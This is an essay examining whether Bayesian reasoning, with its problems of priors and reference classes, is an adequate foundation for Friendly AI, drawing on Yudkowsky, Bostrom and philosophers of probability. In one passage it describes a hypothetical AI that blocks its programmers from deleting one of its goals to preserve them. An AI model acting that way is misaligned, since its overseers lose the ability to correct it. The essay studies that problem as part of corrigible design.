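# Is Bayesian Reasoning an Adequate Foundation for Friendly AI? The Reference Class Problem and the Problem of Priors

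## Bayesian reasoning and its role in Friendly AI

Bayesian reasoning is a method for holding and revising beliefs under uncertainty. A Bayesian reasoner gives each statement a credence, a degree of belief expressed as a probability between 0 and 1, and changes it by a fixed rule when evidence comes in. The method is named after Thomas Bayes, whose essay on the subject appeared in 1763, and it now has a large following in statistics, philosophy and computer science. Friendly AI is the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's term for an advanced AI designed so that its goals and actions reliably benefit humanity. Early plans for Friendly AI had it form its beliefs by Bayesian reasoning.

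Bayes' rule governs how credences change but not where they start, which philosophers call the problem of the priors. It also leaves open which group of cases a probability should come from when a single case belongs to many groups, which is the reference class problem. Bayesians have long argued over both problems, mostly with human reasoners in mind. Mistakes about either could do more harm when a powerful machine acts on its conclusions.

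### Credences and Bayes' theorem

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* sets out two norms that most Bayesians accept. The first, Probabilism, requires credences to obey the rules of probability. No credence is negative, the credences in a full set of mutually exclusive possibilities sum to 1, and the credence in any proposition equals the sum of the credences in the possibilities where it is true. The second, conditionalization, governs how credences change with new evidence. The reasoner sets the credence in every possibility the evidence excludes to zero, then multiplies the rest by a common factor so that they sum to 1 again. This preserves the ratios among the remaining credences, so someone who was twice as confident in one remaining possibility as in another still is.

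Bayes' theorem gives the result of this procedure for a hypothesis H and evidence E:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

P(H) is the prior, the probability the reasoner assigns to the hypothesis before taking the evidence into account. P(E | H) is the likelihood, the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true. P(H | E) is the posterior, the probability of the hypothesis after the update. P(E) is the overall probability of the evidence, calculated by multiplying each rival hypothesis's likelihood by its prior and adding the products.

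In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) works through a medical example. One percent of a population has cancer, and a test misses 2% of cancers and gives a false alarm for 10% of healthy people. Someone who tests positive has about a 9% chance of having cancer, but most people who hear the problem estimate about 90%. In a group of 10,000, 100 people have cancer and 98 of them test positive. Of the 9,900 without cancer, 990 also test positive, so 98 of the 1,088 people who test positive have cancer.

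If only the prior changed, so that 10% of the population had cancer, the same positive result would mean about a 52% chance of cancer. Bayes' theorem doesn't determine which prior to use, or whether to base it on the population. The patient also belongs to an age group, a family and a country, each with its own cancer rate.

A Bayesian reasoner uses its credences to calculate the expected utility of each available action. It multiplies the value of every possible outcome by that outcome's probability and adds up the products, then picks the action with the highest total. Yudkowsky imagines an AI that has a 50% chance of choosing correctly if it guesses what its programmers would approve of, and a 90% chance if it asks them. The AI's decision depends on these probabilities. If a correct choice is worth 100 units and a wrong one nothing, asking has an expected utility of 90 and guessing has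 50, so the AI asks unless asking reduces utility by more than 40 units.

### What the coherence arguments establish

The best-known argument that beliefs should obey the probability laws is the Dutch book argument. Suppose a person has credence 0.75 in a proposition and so will pay 75 dollars for a ticket worth 100 dollars if the proposition is true. The same person has credence 0.30 in its negation and so will pay 30 dollars for a ticket worth 100 dollars if the proposition is false. These credences sum to 1.05 instead of 1. The person buys both tickets for 105 dollars, but exactly one pays out, so they lose 5 dollars whether the proposition is true or false. A set of bets that guarantees a loss is called a Dutch book.

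*Dutch Book Arguments and Consistency* states that a set of credences is consistent if and only if the numbers are the values of a probability function. Anyone whose credences break the probability laws is open to a sure loss, and anyone whose credences obey them is not. People usually cite the first half of this result in favour of Bayesianism, but the second half matters more here because it means that every probability function counts as consistent, including ones that no sane person would adopt.

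The case for conditionalization is a little less direct. Ian Hacking pointed out in 1967 that a person can move from one probability function to another by a different rule and still not face a Dutch book on the new credences, since these also obey the probability laws. Later writers closed this gap by using bets made at different times, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* lists conditionalization among several further principles that philosophers have defended in this way. The betting premise is also open to doubt. Someone who hates the anxiety of gambling may be very confident of a proposition and still reasonably refuse to bet on it. And the threat of losing money seems to be a practical reason for having coherent credences, whereas the argument was meant to show that they are better as beliefs.

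The physicist Richard Cox derived the laws of probability without appealing to bets. He started from a formal version of three assumptions: the plausibility of a proposition is a real number that depends on the information at hand, plausibilities vary in a sensible way with one another, and different ways of working out a plausibility must all give the same answer. A critic can still reject these assumptions, for instance by denying that a single number can capture how strongly someone believes something. That objection is weaker for a machine that has to store its beliefs in some definite form than it is for people.

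Both arguments support coherence, meaning that the reasoner's credences fit together, but neither determines which credences to start with. The encyclopedia's example is a researcher who has seen a hundred ravens, all black. Conditionalization does not guarantee that the researcher will become more confident that the next raven will be black, though it seems obvious that they should. Suppose one hypothesis is that all ravens are black, and another is that the first hundred anyone checks are black while the rest are white. Both predict the observations perfectly, so updating does not change the ratio of their probabilities. A researcher who began ten times more confident in the second hypothesis is still ten times more confident in it after the hundredth bird. Expecting the next raven to be white is absurd, but the researcher has made no mathematical mistake and no bookmaker can exploit the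 belief.

Subjective Bayesians permit any coherent prior, while objective Bayesians want further rules to exclude the strange ones. They have had trouble agreeing on those rules.

### Why Creating Friendly AI built on Bayes

Yudkowsky wanted a probabilistic design for reasons that had at least as much to do with goals as with facts. *Creating Friendly AI* rules out any safety method that relies on the AI's limited intelligence or false beliefs, on the grounds that such methods will eventually fail. This leaves programmers with a problem, because they will probably make mistakes in the goals they write and will need the AI to let them fix those mistakes.

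An AI that is certain of its goals has a motive to stop its programmers from changing them. In Yudkowsky's example, the AI has three top-level goals, which he calls supergoals, and its programmers try to delete the third. The AI predicts that its future self will pursue all three goals if it blocks the change, but only two if it doesn't. Blocking the change better serves its current goals, so the AI blocks it even without malice or a desire for independence.

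The remedy was to make the goals uncertain. In the design that Yudkowsky calls external reference semantics, the content of a supergoal is a set of probabilistic hypotheses about what Friendliness is, and Friendliness is something external to the AI, as the colour of the sky is. The AI acts on its current best description while allowing that it may be wrong. If a plan has a 90% chance of fitting the description, and the description has a 90% chance of being correct, then the plan has an 81% chance of being Friendly. A correction from the programmers becomes information about the AI's goals rather than an attack on them. The AI also has a reason to stay in contact with the programmers, since losing access to them would make it less likely to get the uncertain parts right.

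If goals are hypotheses, something has to connect them to evidence. Yudkowsky gave this role to Bayes' theorem, which he regarded as "the ultimate link between all sensory data and all world-model content". What the programmers type is also sensory data. A statement they type counts as evidence about Friendliness to the extent that the AI expects them to be more likely to type it if it is true than if it is false.

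His main worked example concerns a humbler question, whether curiosity leads to discoveries. A young AI might not see why it should explore, and its programmers might want to tell it. Yudkowsky sets the AI's prior at 10% and imagines 100,000 possible worlds. In 10,000 of them curiosity leads to discoveries and in 90,000 it does not. The AI also has expectations about what the programmer will say in each kind of world:

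| What the programmer says | Worlds where curiosity leads to discoveries | Worlds where it does not | AI's credence afterwards that it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Curiosity leads to discoveries" | 9,000 | 9 | 99.90% |
| "Curiosity does not lead to discoveries" | 100 | 72,000 | 0.14% |
| Nothing | 900 | 17,991 | 4.76% |

When the programmer types that curiosity leads to discoveries, the AI can discard the second and third rows. Curiosity leads to discoveries in 9,000 of the remaining 9,009 worlds, so the AI's credence rises from 10% to 99.90%. If the programmer says nothing, that is weak evidence against this. It lowers the AI's credence from 10% to under 5%, because the AI expects programmers to mention useful habits more often than useless ones.

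Yudkowsky points out that the jump is mostly not due to the programmer's diligence in mentioning true things. In the table, the programmer affirms a true claim 90% of the time, and halving that to 45% only lowers the posterior to 99.80%. The jump depends mainly on how rarely the AI expects the programmer to affirm a false claim, which is in only 9 worlds out of 90,000, or 0.01%. If that figure were 1%, the posterior would be only about 91%, and if it were 10%, the posterior would be 50%.

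Yudkowsky admits that the numbers came "out of a hat" and wonders whether explicit numerical probabilities are a good idea. The same structure applies to goals. In a parallel example, the AI is initially 90% confident that an action is Friendly. After the programmer types that the action is unFriendly, the AI's credence that it is unFriendly rises from 10% to 99.90%.

This property is attractive in a machine that its makers need to be able to correct, and it follows from the mathematics without any special rule about obedience. But the example also shows how much the designers have to specify by hand. The 10% is plainly a prior, but so is the 0.01%, which is a belief about human reliability that the AI holds before the programmer has typed anything. The 0.01% also has far more influence on the outcome. In the early stages, the AI gets this belief from the programmers themselves, which limits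 how far their assurances can win its trust. An AI that started with 10% in place of the 0.01% would be just as coherent but much harder to correct.

### How the gaps reached the research agenda

About a decade later, in 2011 and 2012, Luke Muehlhauser of the Singularity Institute, which had published *Creating Friendly AI*, drew up two lists of open problems for researchers who wanted to help. Both gaps appear on these lists. The 2011 list includes the questions of how an ideal agent with infinite computing power would choose an ideal prior, and whether researchers need to solve anthropics, the study of how to reason from the fact of one's own existence and position, or whether it is just a confusion arising from badly specified problems.

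A Friendly AI needs an accurate model of the world, because good goals are of little use if it is wrong about what its actions will do. Muehlhauser later described Solomonoff induction, a formal scheme that favours simple hypotheses, as perhaps the best available account of learning, but he thought it was not enough. Even an agent with a powerful approximation of it could draw radically wrong conclusions through anthropic bias if it never met enough evidence to move far from its priors. Several people had proposed solutions, but none had gained wide acceptance. *Creating Friendly AI* had treated the prior mainly as a number that a programmer's statement could overwhelm, whereas on Muehlhauser's view there may be questions on which the AI never receives such a statement.

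Some in the same circle went further. *Metaphilosophical Mysteries*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, lists among philosophy's recent discoveries that expected utility maximisation with Bayesian updating and the leading candidate for a prior are both probably wrong or incomplete. This is progress in philosophy, as the post says, but it does not reassure anyone planning to build on either idea.

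The philosopher Nick Bostrom brought the issue to a wider readership with his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He listed four components that any project to build a superintelligent AI should be able to justify: the content of its goals, its decision theory, its epistemology, and whether humans review its plans before it acts. Epistemology covers what prior the AI should have, what other assumptions it should make about the world, and what theory of anthropics it should use. This puts both gaps, the choice of prior and the theory of anthropics, on the same footing as the choice of goals.

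Bostrom argues that an AI with a badly flawed prior could still be competent enough to be dangerous, because the prior might work well nearly everywhere and mislead the AI on just one matter of great importance. The clearest example is a prior that gives zero probability to the universe being infinite. Bayes' theorem multiplies the prior by the likelihood, so the posterior would stay at zero however strong the astronomical evidence became, even if the AI could design better telescopes than any human.

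Bostrom thought the choice of epistemology left more room for error than one might like, but he saw more hope of convergence there than in the choice of goals or decision theory, because plentiful evidence tends to wash out moderate differences between priors. How reassuring this is depends on which differences count as moderate and which questions have plentiful evidence. No amount of evidence would be enough in the case of the infinite universe.

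### What "adequate foundation" could mean

People who argue about whether Bayesian reasoning is an adequate foundation for Friendly AI are often arguing about different claims. *Against strong bayesianism*, an essay sceptical of Bayesianism's use for thinking about advanced AI, argues against the philosophical position that Bayesianism defines an ideal of rationality, one that should inform how we think about less capable reasoners. It explicitly does not object to Bayesian statistical methods. That distinction is useful, but discussions of Friendly AI need to separate at least three claims.

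Bayesian reasoning might be adequate as a standard for ideal belief, describing how a reasoner with unlimited time and memory ought to think. The Dutch book and Cox arguments are directly relevant to this reading. The usual complaint is that the standard is too demanding, since it requires arbitrarily precise credences and full confidence in every logical truth, even unproved ones. Bayesians reply, among other things, that an ideal can be worth approaching even if no one can reach it. The problem of priors is different because it concerns what the ideal is rather than whether anyone can meet it. If a white-raven believer meets the standard, then either the standard is incomplete or ideal belief is more permissive than most people suppose.

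Bayesian reasoning might instead be adequate as **a blueprint for building a system**. In that role, limits on computation matter a great deal. Bayesian networks are a common way to store many connected probabilities, but there is no known method that is fast in general for calculating with them exactly, or even for approximating the answer to a guaranteed accuracy. An engineer can use methods that usually work, but cannot wait for philosophers to agree on how to choose a prior, because a program needs one before it can update.

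Bayesian reasoning might also be adequate as **a basis for a safety guarantee**, an argument made in advance that the AI will not cause serious harm. This is the most demanding of the three readings. If the true rate of false affirmations were 10%, the earlier AI, which expects its programmer to make one 0.01% of the time, would reason flawlessly and still become 99.90% sure of a claim that deserves 50%. A safety case that used the AI's own probabilities would contain the same error, and nothing in the calculation would reveal it.

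With these readings apart, the argument from the two gaps can go into numbered steps:

1. An AI that maximises expected utility will reliably benefit people only if its credences are close enough to the truth on the questions that matter for their welfare.
2. What those credences are, after any given evidence, depends on the AI's prior and in some cases on its choice of reference class.
3. Bayes' theorem and the coherence arguments do not single out one prior or one reference class.
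4. On some questions that matter for human welfare, the evidence an AI has when it acts will not bring the different coherent choices into agreement.
5. So two AIs with the same goals and the same evidence could both reason without a single Bayesian error, and one could benefit people while the other harmed them.
6. An adequate foundation for Friendly AI would exclude the harmful one.
7. Therefore Bayesian reasoning is not, by itself, an adequate foundation for Friendly AI.

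The second and third steps are hard to dispute, at least for priors, since the cancer test shows that conclusions depend on them and the ravens example shows that there is freedom in choosing them. The fourth step is much more open to dispute. It is a claim about the world and about how much an AI will have learned by the time it has to act, and Muehlhauser's warning and Bostrom's hope of convergence support opposite answers.

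The sixth step is true almost by definition if "foundation" means the basis for a safety guarantee. If it means a standard for ideal belief, a Bayesian can reject the step on the ground that a theory of good reasoning was never meant to guarantee good results from bad starting points. Because the conclusion includes the words "by itself", a defender can also accept the whole argument and propose adding what is missing, a well-chosen prior and a rule for reference classes. The defence then depends on whether there are any good candidates. A critic who wants to drop the Bayesian framework altogether has to show that the replacement does better, since any system that generalises from past cases to new ones must start with some assumptions about which generalisations to prefer.

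## The reference class problem for ordinary events

The English logician John Venn described the reference class problem in 1866 using an imaginary man, John Smith. Smith is 50, English and consumptive (he has tuberculosis), and someone wants to know whether he will live to 61. If eight in ten men of 50 survive another eleven years, the rate for his age group gives him an 80% chance. But men of 50, Englishmen and consumptives die at different rates, and nothing about Smith shows which group's rate to use, since he belongs to all three.

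Venn made up figures for another John Smith, aged 30, who lives in India and has cancer. Of men aged 30, 98 in 100 live another year, compared with 90 in 100 residents of India and 20 in 100 men with cancer. These statistics can all be true because each describes a different group, but they suggest conflicting probabilities that Smith himself will live another year. This kind of conflict doesn't arise in ordinary logic. If no man with this cancer lives five years, then Smith won't either, and no true premise about residents of India could lead to the opposite conclusion.

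Hans Reichenbach, a German philosopher of science, gave the problem its name. He wrote in 1949 that to find the probability of a single event, one must first place it in a reference class, the set of cases from which its probability will come. The same event fits into many classes, and these give different probabilities. In *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, Roth and Tolbert (2025) define the problem more strictly, as arising when an individual belongs to two classes, neither class lies inside the other, and the outcome has a different frequency in each. This section covers classes of ordinary cases, such as patients and travellers, and leaves aside classes of observers, which raise further questions.

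### The narrowest class with reliable statistics

Reichenbach's rule was to use the narrowest class that has reliable statistics. For a man of 21 with tuberculosis, that means people of 21 with tuberculosis, if there are enough data on them. Philosophers use the term "direct inference" for this kind of step from a frequency in a class to a credence about one member.

Members of a narrow class have more in common with the person in question. Smith is an animal, and Venn supposed that 99 animals in 100 die within a year, but no insurer would use that rate to price Smith's life insurance. However, a narrow class also has fewer cases to count. In a class of 40 patients, harm to one more patient raises the rate of harm from 5% to 7.5%, while in a class of 4,000 the change would be too small to notice. The narrowest class contains only Smith, so the frequency of death in it is either 0 or 1, and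 nobody will know which until the outcome has occurred and a prediction is no longer useful.

The philosopher Alan Hájek criticised Reichenbach's rule in a 2007 article. Reliability comes in degrees, and the rule doesn't specify how much of it to give up for a closer match, so two careful statisticians could choose different classes and give Smith different probabilities. There may also be no single narrowest class.

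Venn had already given the standard example of this. Suppose that living in Madeira harms nine in ten Englishmen and benefits nine in ten consumptives. Should Smith, a consumptive Englishman, go to Madeira? Neither class contains the other, so neither is narrower. Figures for consumptive Englishmen would settle this, but suppose there are none. Thorn, in *A Formal Solution to Reichenbach’s Reference Class Problem*, notes that Reichenbach saw no formal solution to such cases and thought one could only collect more information about the overlap between the classes.

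Venn thought that someone forced to choose would use the figures for consumptives, because the state of a man's lungs probably matters more to his health than his birthplace. That is sensible, but it relies on knowledge of causes that neither set of figures contains. The figures would be the same whether nearly all consumptive Englishmen in Madeira died or nearly all recovered.

This didn't bother Venn much, because he held that probability concerns only long series of cases. An insurer could charge Smith either the English rate or the consumptive rate and break even in the long run, provided that customers didn't pick their own category. If they did, they would all declare themselves consumptive to pay less, and the tables would then be wrong. Venn held that nothing follows about Smith himself. This is consistent, but it doesn't help a doctor who has to advise one patient.

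### Why Bayesians have the problem too

Frequentists face this problem because they define probability as the frequency of an outcome in a class. In a 2007 article, Hájek argued that Bayesians face it too, even though a credence can be about a single event and needs no class to define it. He presented his argument as a dilemma.

One side is radical subjectivism, the view of the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti, which permits any coherent credences. Someone who has studied both Madeira figures may have any coherent credence that Smith will benefit. The reference class problem never comes up, because the view doesn't require credences to match frequencies. But it also offers no guidance on which coherent credences to have, and no grounds for criticizing the researcher who expects the next raven to be white.

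The alternative is to require credences to fit something in the world, such as known frequencies, but this again raises the question of which frequency to use. Using chances instead of frequencies does not help much. The philosopher David Lewis proposed that a person who knows the objective chance of a single event should set their credence equal to it, which would solve the problem for anyone who knew the chance. However, Lewis's chances depend on the complete history of the world up to the time in question. Nobody knows that history, so doctors estimate a patient's chances from frequencies in groups of similar patients, and they have to choose the groups.

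*The Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (Devanesan 2023) responds to Jonathan Fuller's argument that doctors should interpret an individual patient's risk as a credence. Suppose 3% of a population have a heart attack within ten years. A patient from that population may also have diabetes, smoke or be an athlete, and each of these groups has a different rate. Calling the patient's risk a credence leaves the doctor with the same conflicting rates. Devanesan also considers a patient who takes two drugs whose separate effects are known but whose interaction is not. The effects might add up, cancel out or do damage. Devanesan concludes that no credence would be rational in such a case. An orthodox Bayesian can't accept that, because a Bayesian reasoner always has some credence, but it is fair to ask what that credence is based on.

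Hájek separates a metaphysical problem from an epistemological one. The metaphysical problem is that there seems to be no such thing as Smith's probability of dying, because the number depends on which class he is placed in and no class is privileged. The epistemological problem is that someone making a decision about Smith needs to know which number to use.

Hájek answers the metaphysical problem by taking conditional probability as basic. Textbooks usually define the probability of A given B as a ratio, P(A and B) / P(B), which makes conditional probabilities depend on unconditional ones. Smith would then need an unconditional probability of dying, and it is hard to see what could fix it. On Hájek's view, Smith has one probability of dying given that he is English and another given that he is consumptive, but no unconditional probability of dying. These two numbers don't conflict, just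 as a town can be 40 miles from one city and 90 miles from another. But the epistemological problem is just as hard as before, because a doctor still has to act on one number, and making every probability conditional does not settle which condition she should use.

### Conditioning on everything known

The natural Bayesian reply is that Smith's doctor should use the probability given everything she has learned about him, including that he is English, consumptive and 50. She then doesn't have to choose between the probability given that he is English and the probability given that he is consumptive. Philosophers call this the requirement of total evidence.

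This is a good reply, and it can do better than picking a class. Roth and Tolbert discuss a puzzle in which 1,000 people attend a rodeo and only 10 of them pay. Ten attendees are former Boy Scouts, of whom 9 paid, and 3 are Canadians, of whom 2 paid. Alfred is the only Canadian former Boy Scout. The probability that he failed to pay seems to be 99%, 10% or 33%, depending on whether he is classed as an attendee, a Scout or a Canadian. But the figures together imply that he paid. Nine Scouts and two Canadians would make eleven payers, but only ten people paid, so someone in both groups must have paid, and only Alfred is in both.

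Most cases are harder. The requirement of total evidence identifies the right conditional probability, but not its value. If there are many records of people who match the full description, they largely determine the value. But a detailed description usually matches few records or none, and then the value depends on the reasoner's prior, which includes its beliefs about how the different traits combine.

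Suppose a medical AI may give a treatment only if its credence that the treatment will seriously harm the patient is below 5%. In one study, the treatment harmed 300 of 10,000 patients who carried a certain gene (3%). In another, it harmed 400 of 5,000 patients with kidney disease (8%). The AI's patient has both the gene and kidney disease. Neither study recorded the other trait, so there are no data on people who have both.

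Thorn points out that two frequencies like these put no constraint on the frequency in the overlap. If each study happened to include 200 people with both traits, the treatment might have harmed all 200 of them or none, and the published figures would be the same. The AI therefore has to fall back on its prior:

| What the AI assumes about patients with both traits | Its credence in harm | Does it treat? |
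|---|---|---|
| The gene determines the risk | 3% | Yes |
| Kidney disease determines the risk | 8% | No |
| Either of the above, with equal credence | 5.5% | No |
| The traits are independent evidence, and the treatment harms 2% of all patients | 11.6% | No |
| The traits are independent evidence, and the treatment harms 5% of all patients | 4.9% | Yes |
| Every level of risk from 0% to 100% is equally likely | 50% | No |

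An AI that is unsure which trait determines the risk will treat the patient only if its credence that the gene does is above 60%, because at 60% the expected risk is 0.6 × 3% + 0.4 × 8% = 5%. The final row applies the principle of indifference, the idea that a reasoner with no relevant information should give every possibility equal weight.

In the rows about independent evidence, the AI assumes that kidney disease is equally common among carriers and non-carriers of the gene, both within the group of harmed patients and within the group of unharmed ones. The calculation is easiest in odds, where a risk of 3% is 3/97:

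odds for both traits = (odds for the gene × odds for kidney disease) / odds for all patients

If the treatment harms 2% of all patients, this comes to (3/97 × 8/92) / (2/98), or about 0.13, a probability of 11.6%. Both traits raise the risk above the average, so a patient with both is at higher risk than a patient with only one. If the treatment harms 5% of all patients, the gene is protective and slightly more than offsets the effect of the kidney disease.

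Every row of the table is coherent and consistent with both studies, so the reference class problem has become the problem of priors. Two AIs with the same goal, evidence and safety limit but different priors could treat this patient differently, and neither would have made a Bayesian error.

A defender could object that a competent medical AI would know more than this. It would know some pharmacology, and it might have records of many other pairs of genes and diseases from which to learn how such traits usually combine. This is true, and being able to use such knowledge is an advantage of the Bayesian approach over a rule based only on class frequencies. But the AI would then face the same problem, perhaps in a milder form, when deciding which other pairs resemble this one. It could count all pairs of a gene and a disease, only those that involve the kidneys, or only those for the same type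 of drug.

New data would help too. The AI that starts with equal credence in 3% and 8% would lower its credence in harm from 5.5% to about 3.3% if it learned that 50 patients with both traits had received the treatment without harm, and it could then go ahead. But it can't gather those data itself, because its safety limit forbids it from treating the first such patient. An AI that started with an estimate below that limit would treat these patients and collect the data.

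### Rules that combine the classes directly

Some philosophers have tried to find a general rule for turning the class frequencies into a credence without a prior about the overlap. Thorn compares three proposals. The most cautious comes from Henry Kyburg and Choh Man Teng, who in 2001 recommended the smallest interval that contains both frequencies. For the AI's patient, that is 3% to 8%. The 5% limit falls inside the interval, so the designers would need another rule for such cases. They could make the AI refuse whenever any part of the interval is above the limit, but that is safe only if going without treatment is safe. The actual risk can also fall well outside the interval. It is 11.6% if the traits are independent evidence and the treatment harms 2% of all patients.

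John Pollock's 2011 proposal gives a single number. Pollock considered every way of arranging two classes and an outcome in a very large population that matches the known frequencies. In nearly all of these arrangements, the frequency in the overlap is close to the value from the odds formula above. Pollock inferred that a reasoner should be almost certain of that value. Thorn finds this far too strong, because the reasoner would be nearly certain about a group that no one has examined. The proposal also seems to choose a particular prior rather than do without one, because the argument works only if every arrangement is equally likely.

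Pollock's rule also requires the frequency of the outcome in the whole population, which he takes to be the set of all objects. Thorn objects that this leads to peculiar results. If 1% of all objects have some property, and half the members of each of two classes have it, the rule gives 99% for objects in both classes. The result is less peculiar for a more sensible population, such as all patients who receive a treatment, where each class could be the patients with a trait that raises their risk from 1% to 50%. But someone has to choose that population, which is itself a reference class.

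Thorn's own solution pairs every patient in one class with every patient in the other, then keeps only the pairs in which both patients come to harm or neither does. Suppose 3 of 100 patients with the gene come to harm, and 8 of 100 patients with kidney disease do. There are 3 × 8 = 24 pairs in which both come to harm and 97 × 92 = 8,924 in which neither does, so the share of harmed pairs is 24 out of 8,948, or 0.27%. The AI's patient belongs to both classes, so he can be paired with himself. That pair always remains, because he can't be both harmed and unharmed. Thorn argues that the class of remaining pairs is more specific than either original class, so anyone who prefers narrower classes should prefer its frequency.

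Thorn's rule gives attractive results in some cases. If 60% of the residents on one side of a building own cars, and 40% of those on the third floor do, the rule gives a 50% probability that a third-floor resident on that side owns one. Its result in the medical case is much less attractive, because it gives a 0.27% probability of harm regardless of how often the treatment harms patients in general. If the treatment harms 2% of all patients, then the gene and the kidney disease are each associated with a higher risk than average, yet the rule implies that a patient with both has about one-seventh of the average risk, so an AI that followed it would treat him with great confidence.

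A referee also raised a technical worry. Thorn could have used triples, with one member from the first class and two from the second, which form an even more specific class. With frequencies of 75% and 25%, pairs give 50% and triples give 25%. To fix this, Thorn limits the length of the combinations, but admits to knowing of no direct and compelling argument for such a limit.

### Direct inference and conditionalization

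The narrowest-class rule is also hard to combine with conditionalization. Suppose a reasoner knows that 17% of people aged 21 develop a cough within a year, and that 97% of people aged 21 with tuberculosis do. When it learns that a certain man is 21, the rule gives a credence of 17% that he will develop a cough. If it also learns that he has tuberculosis, the rule gives 97%. If it instead learns that he does not have tuberculosis, the rule seems to give 17% again, because the reasoner has no separate figure for people without the disease.

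These three credences cannot all come from one prior. Under conditionalization, the reasoner's credence before it finds out about the tuberculosis has to be a weighted average of the credences it would have afterwards. If s is its credence that the man has tuberculosis, then

0.17 = 0.97s + 0.17(1 − s)

and the only solution is s = 0. The reasoner would have to be certain in advance that he is not ill.

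The obvious repair is to lower the last credence, and for this example that is surely right. The 17% figure covers all 21-year-olds, including those with tuberculosis, so the rate among those without it must be below 17%. But almost everyone lacks some combination of factors that raises the risk of a cough. A reasoner who learned only that this was true of the man, and not what the factors were, would have to lower its credence below 17%. The statistics don't determine by how much, so the amount has to come from the prior.

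Some objective Bayesians keep the narrowest-class rule and give up conditionalization as a universal requirement. For each body of evidence, their reasoner works out new probabilities that are constrained by the known frequencies and otherwise as non-committal as possible. The three credences about the man's cough then belong to three different probability functions, so they need not average out. The approach is consistent, but anyone who adopts it for an AI can no longer appeal to the standard arguments for conditionalization.

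### Predictions about many people

Machine-learning models do not avoid the reference class problem. According to Roth and Tolbert, training a model amounts to automatically finding groups of similar cases, and different models may group the same person differently. They argue that using models to make predictions about thousands of people, as hospitals and insurers do, makes the problem smaller rather than larger.

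Suppose two models predict how likely patients are to return to hospital within 12 weeks, and both match the observed rates in every group checked so far. For some 10,000 patients, however, the first model gives an average probability of 3% and the second gives 8%. These patients are themselves a large reference class. The first model implies that about 300 of them will return, and the second implies about 800. The hospital can count how many do, and the count must show that at least one model is wrong. Its designers can then correct it and look for the next area of disagreement. Two models that have been through this process cannot differ greatly about a large share of the patients.

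This is probably the most useful of the recent results for anyone building a system, because it replaces an argument about the right class with a test. Roth and Tolbert say that the problem remains for predictions about a single individual. The test works only when the models disagree about many people and someone can observe what happens to them. It can be run for patients with both the gene and kidney disease once enough of them have had the treatment, but not for a decision that an AI makes only once.

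## Bostrom's reference class of observers

Some questions concern the reasoner's own place in the world, such as whether humanity is near the start or the end of its history. To answer them, a reasoner may need a reference class of observers that includes itself. *Anthropic Bias* (Bostrom, 2002), a book about the bias that arises because evidence always needs an observer, gives the fullest treatment of such classes. Bostrom's theory gives exact probabilities once someone has chosen a reference class, but it only partly settles which class to choose.

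### Freak observers

A selection effect occurs when the method of collecting data favours some cases over others. In an example from *A Primer on the Anthropic Principle*, someone catches a hundred fish, all longer than six inches. The catch is no evidence that the pond lacks smaller fish if they can slip through the net. Bostrom (2005) gives the real case of the magazine *Literary Digest*, which predicted from a large survey in 1936 that Franklin Roosevelt would lose the US presidential election by a wide margin. He won in a landslide. The magazine had taken its addresses mainly from telephone books and car registries, so it missed many poor voters, who favoured Roosevelt.

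Observation selection effects come from the observer rather than the measuring instrument. For example, the fact that intelligent life evolved on Earth doesn't show that it evolves easily, because everyone who asks how easily it evolves lives on a planet where it did, however rare such planets are.

The physicist Brandon Carter drew attention to such effects in 1974, but his principles only ruled out observations that nobody could make. Bostrom also wanted to assign probabilities to the observations that remained. Suppose a theory implies that there are 100 universes, of which 90 are lifeless, nine contain a million observers each and one contains a billion. Carter's principles imply that we won't observe a lifeless universe, but not which of the other two kinds we should expect to observe. More than 99% of all observers live in the most crowded universe, so on Bostrom's view the theory predicts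 that we almost certainly live there too.

His main argument for a probabilistic rule concerns the size of the universe. Black holes emit radiation at random, and each has a minuscule probability of emitting any given physical object, including a human brain in a particular state. In a large enough universe, this happens somewhere. In *Anthropic Principles*, a chapter of the book, Bostrom calls such brains freak observers. Some of them seem to remember taking readings from instruments that never existed. If the universe is infinite, as many cosmologists think, then for every observation a human could make, someone somewhere makes it.

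This threatens to make theories about such a universe untestable. Astronomers measure the temperature of the cosmic microwave background, the faint radiation left over from the Big Bang, at about 2.7 kelvin. A rival theory might put the true figure at 3.1 kelvin. Both theories imply that some observer measures 2.7, so that evidence has a likelihood of 1 under each, and Bayes' theorem leaves the ratio of their probabilities unchanged. Better telescopes wouldn't help. The same argument applies to any theory about anything, provided the universe is big enough.

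Bostrom (2002) argues in *Self-Locating Belief in Big Worlds* that assuming our observations are accurate does not solve the problem, because random processes can also produce working instruments and a patch of space at an unusual temperature. Even if the background is generally 3.1 kelvin, a few observers will correctly measure 2.7 kelvin where they are.

His solution begins by stating the evidence more carefully. We know that *we* measured 2.7 kelvin, not just that somebody did. Philosophers call this extra knowledge indexical information, meaning information about who, where or when one is. Nearly everyone who takes the measurement gets 2.7 if the true figure is 2.7, but only a tiny minority do if it is 3.1. A reasoner that treats itself as a random observer is therefore far more likely to get 2.7 on the first theory, so the measurement supports that theory after all.

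### The Self-Sampling Assumption

Bostrom calls this rule the Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA). Under SSA, a reasoner treats itself as a random sample from all the actual observers in its reference class. SSA is a rule about how the reasoner's credences should depend on the fractions of observers in different situations, and it doesn't assume that a random process actually assigned souls to bodies.

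The simplest example in *Thought Experiments Supporting the Self-Sampling Assumption* is a world consisting of a dungeon with 100 prisoners, each in a separate cell. Ninety of the cells are blue on the outside and ten are red. A prisoner who knows only this should have a credence of 90% that his cell is blue. If all the prisoners bet on blue, 90% of them win, whereas only about half would win if they bet by tossing coins. There is also a Dutch book argument for the prisoners as a group: if they all have the same credence and it isn't 90%, a bookmaker can offer them bets on which they are certain to lose money overall.

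Bostrom's reference class has a different purpose from those in ordinary statistics. John Smith's doctor can get a frequency by counting how many consumptives die, and she doesn't have to be consumptive herself. Under SSA, the reasoner has to belong to the class, and uses it to work out the likelihood of its own evidence on each theory. Nobody can count the members, since many of them may live in other galaxies or in the future, and their number usually depends on the theory being tested.

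The limits of the reference class often make no difference when every theory under consideration implies the same number of observers. Suppose polar bears occupy ten of the blue cells. A human prisoner knows he isn't a bear, so he works out his credence that his cell is blue from the remaining 90 cells, 80 of which are blue. He gets 80/90 whether or not bears count as observers. The choice of class starts to matter when the theories imply different numbers of observers.

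### Incubator

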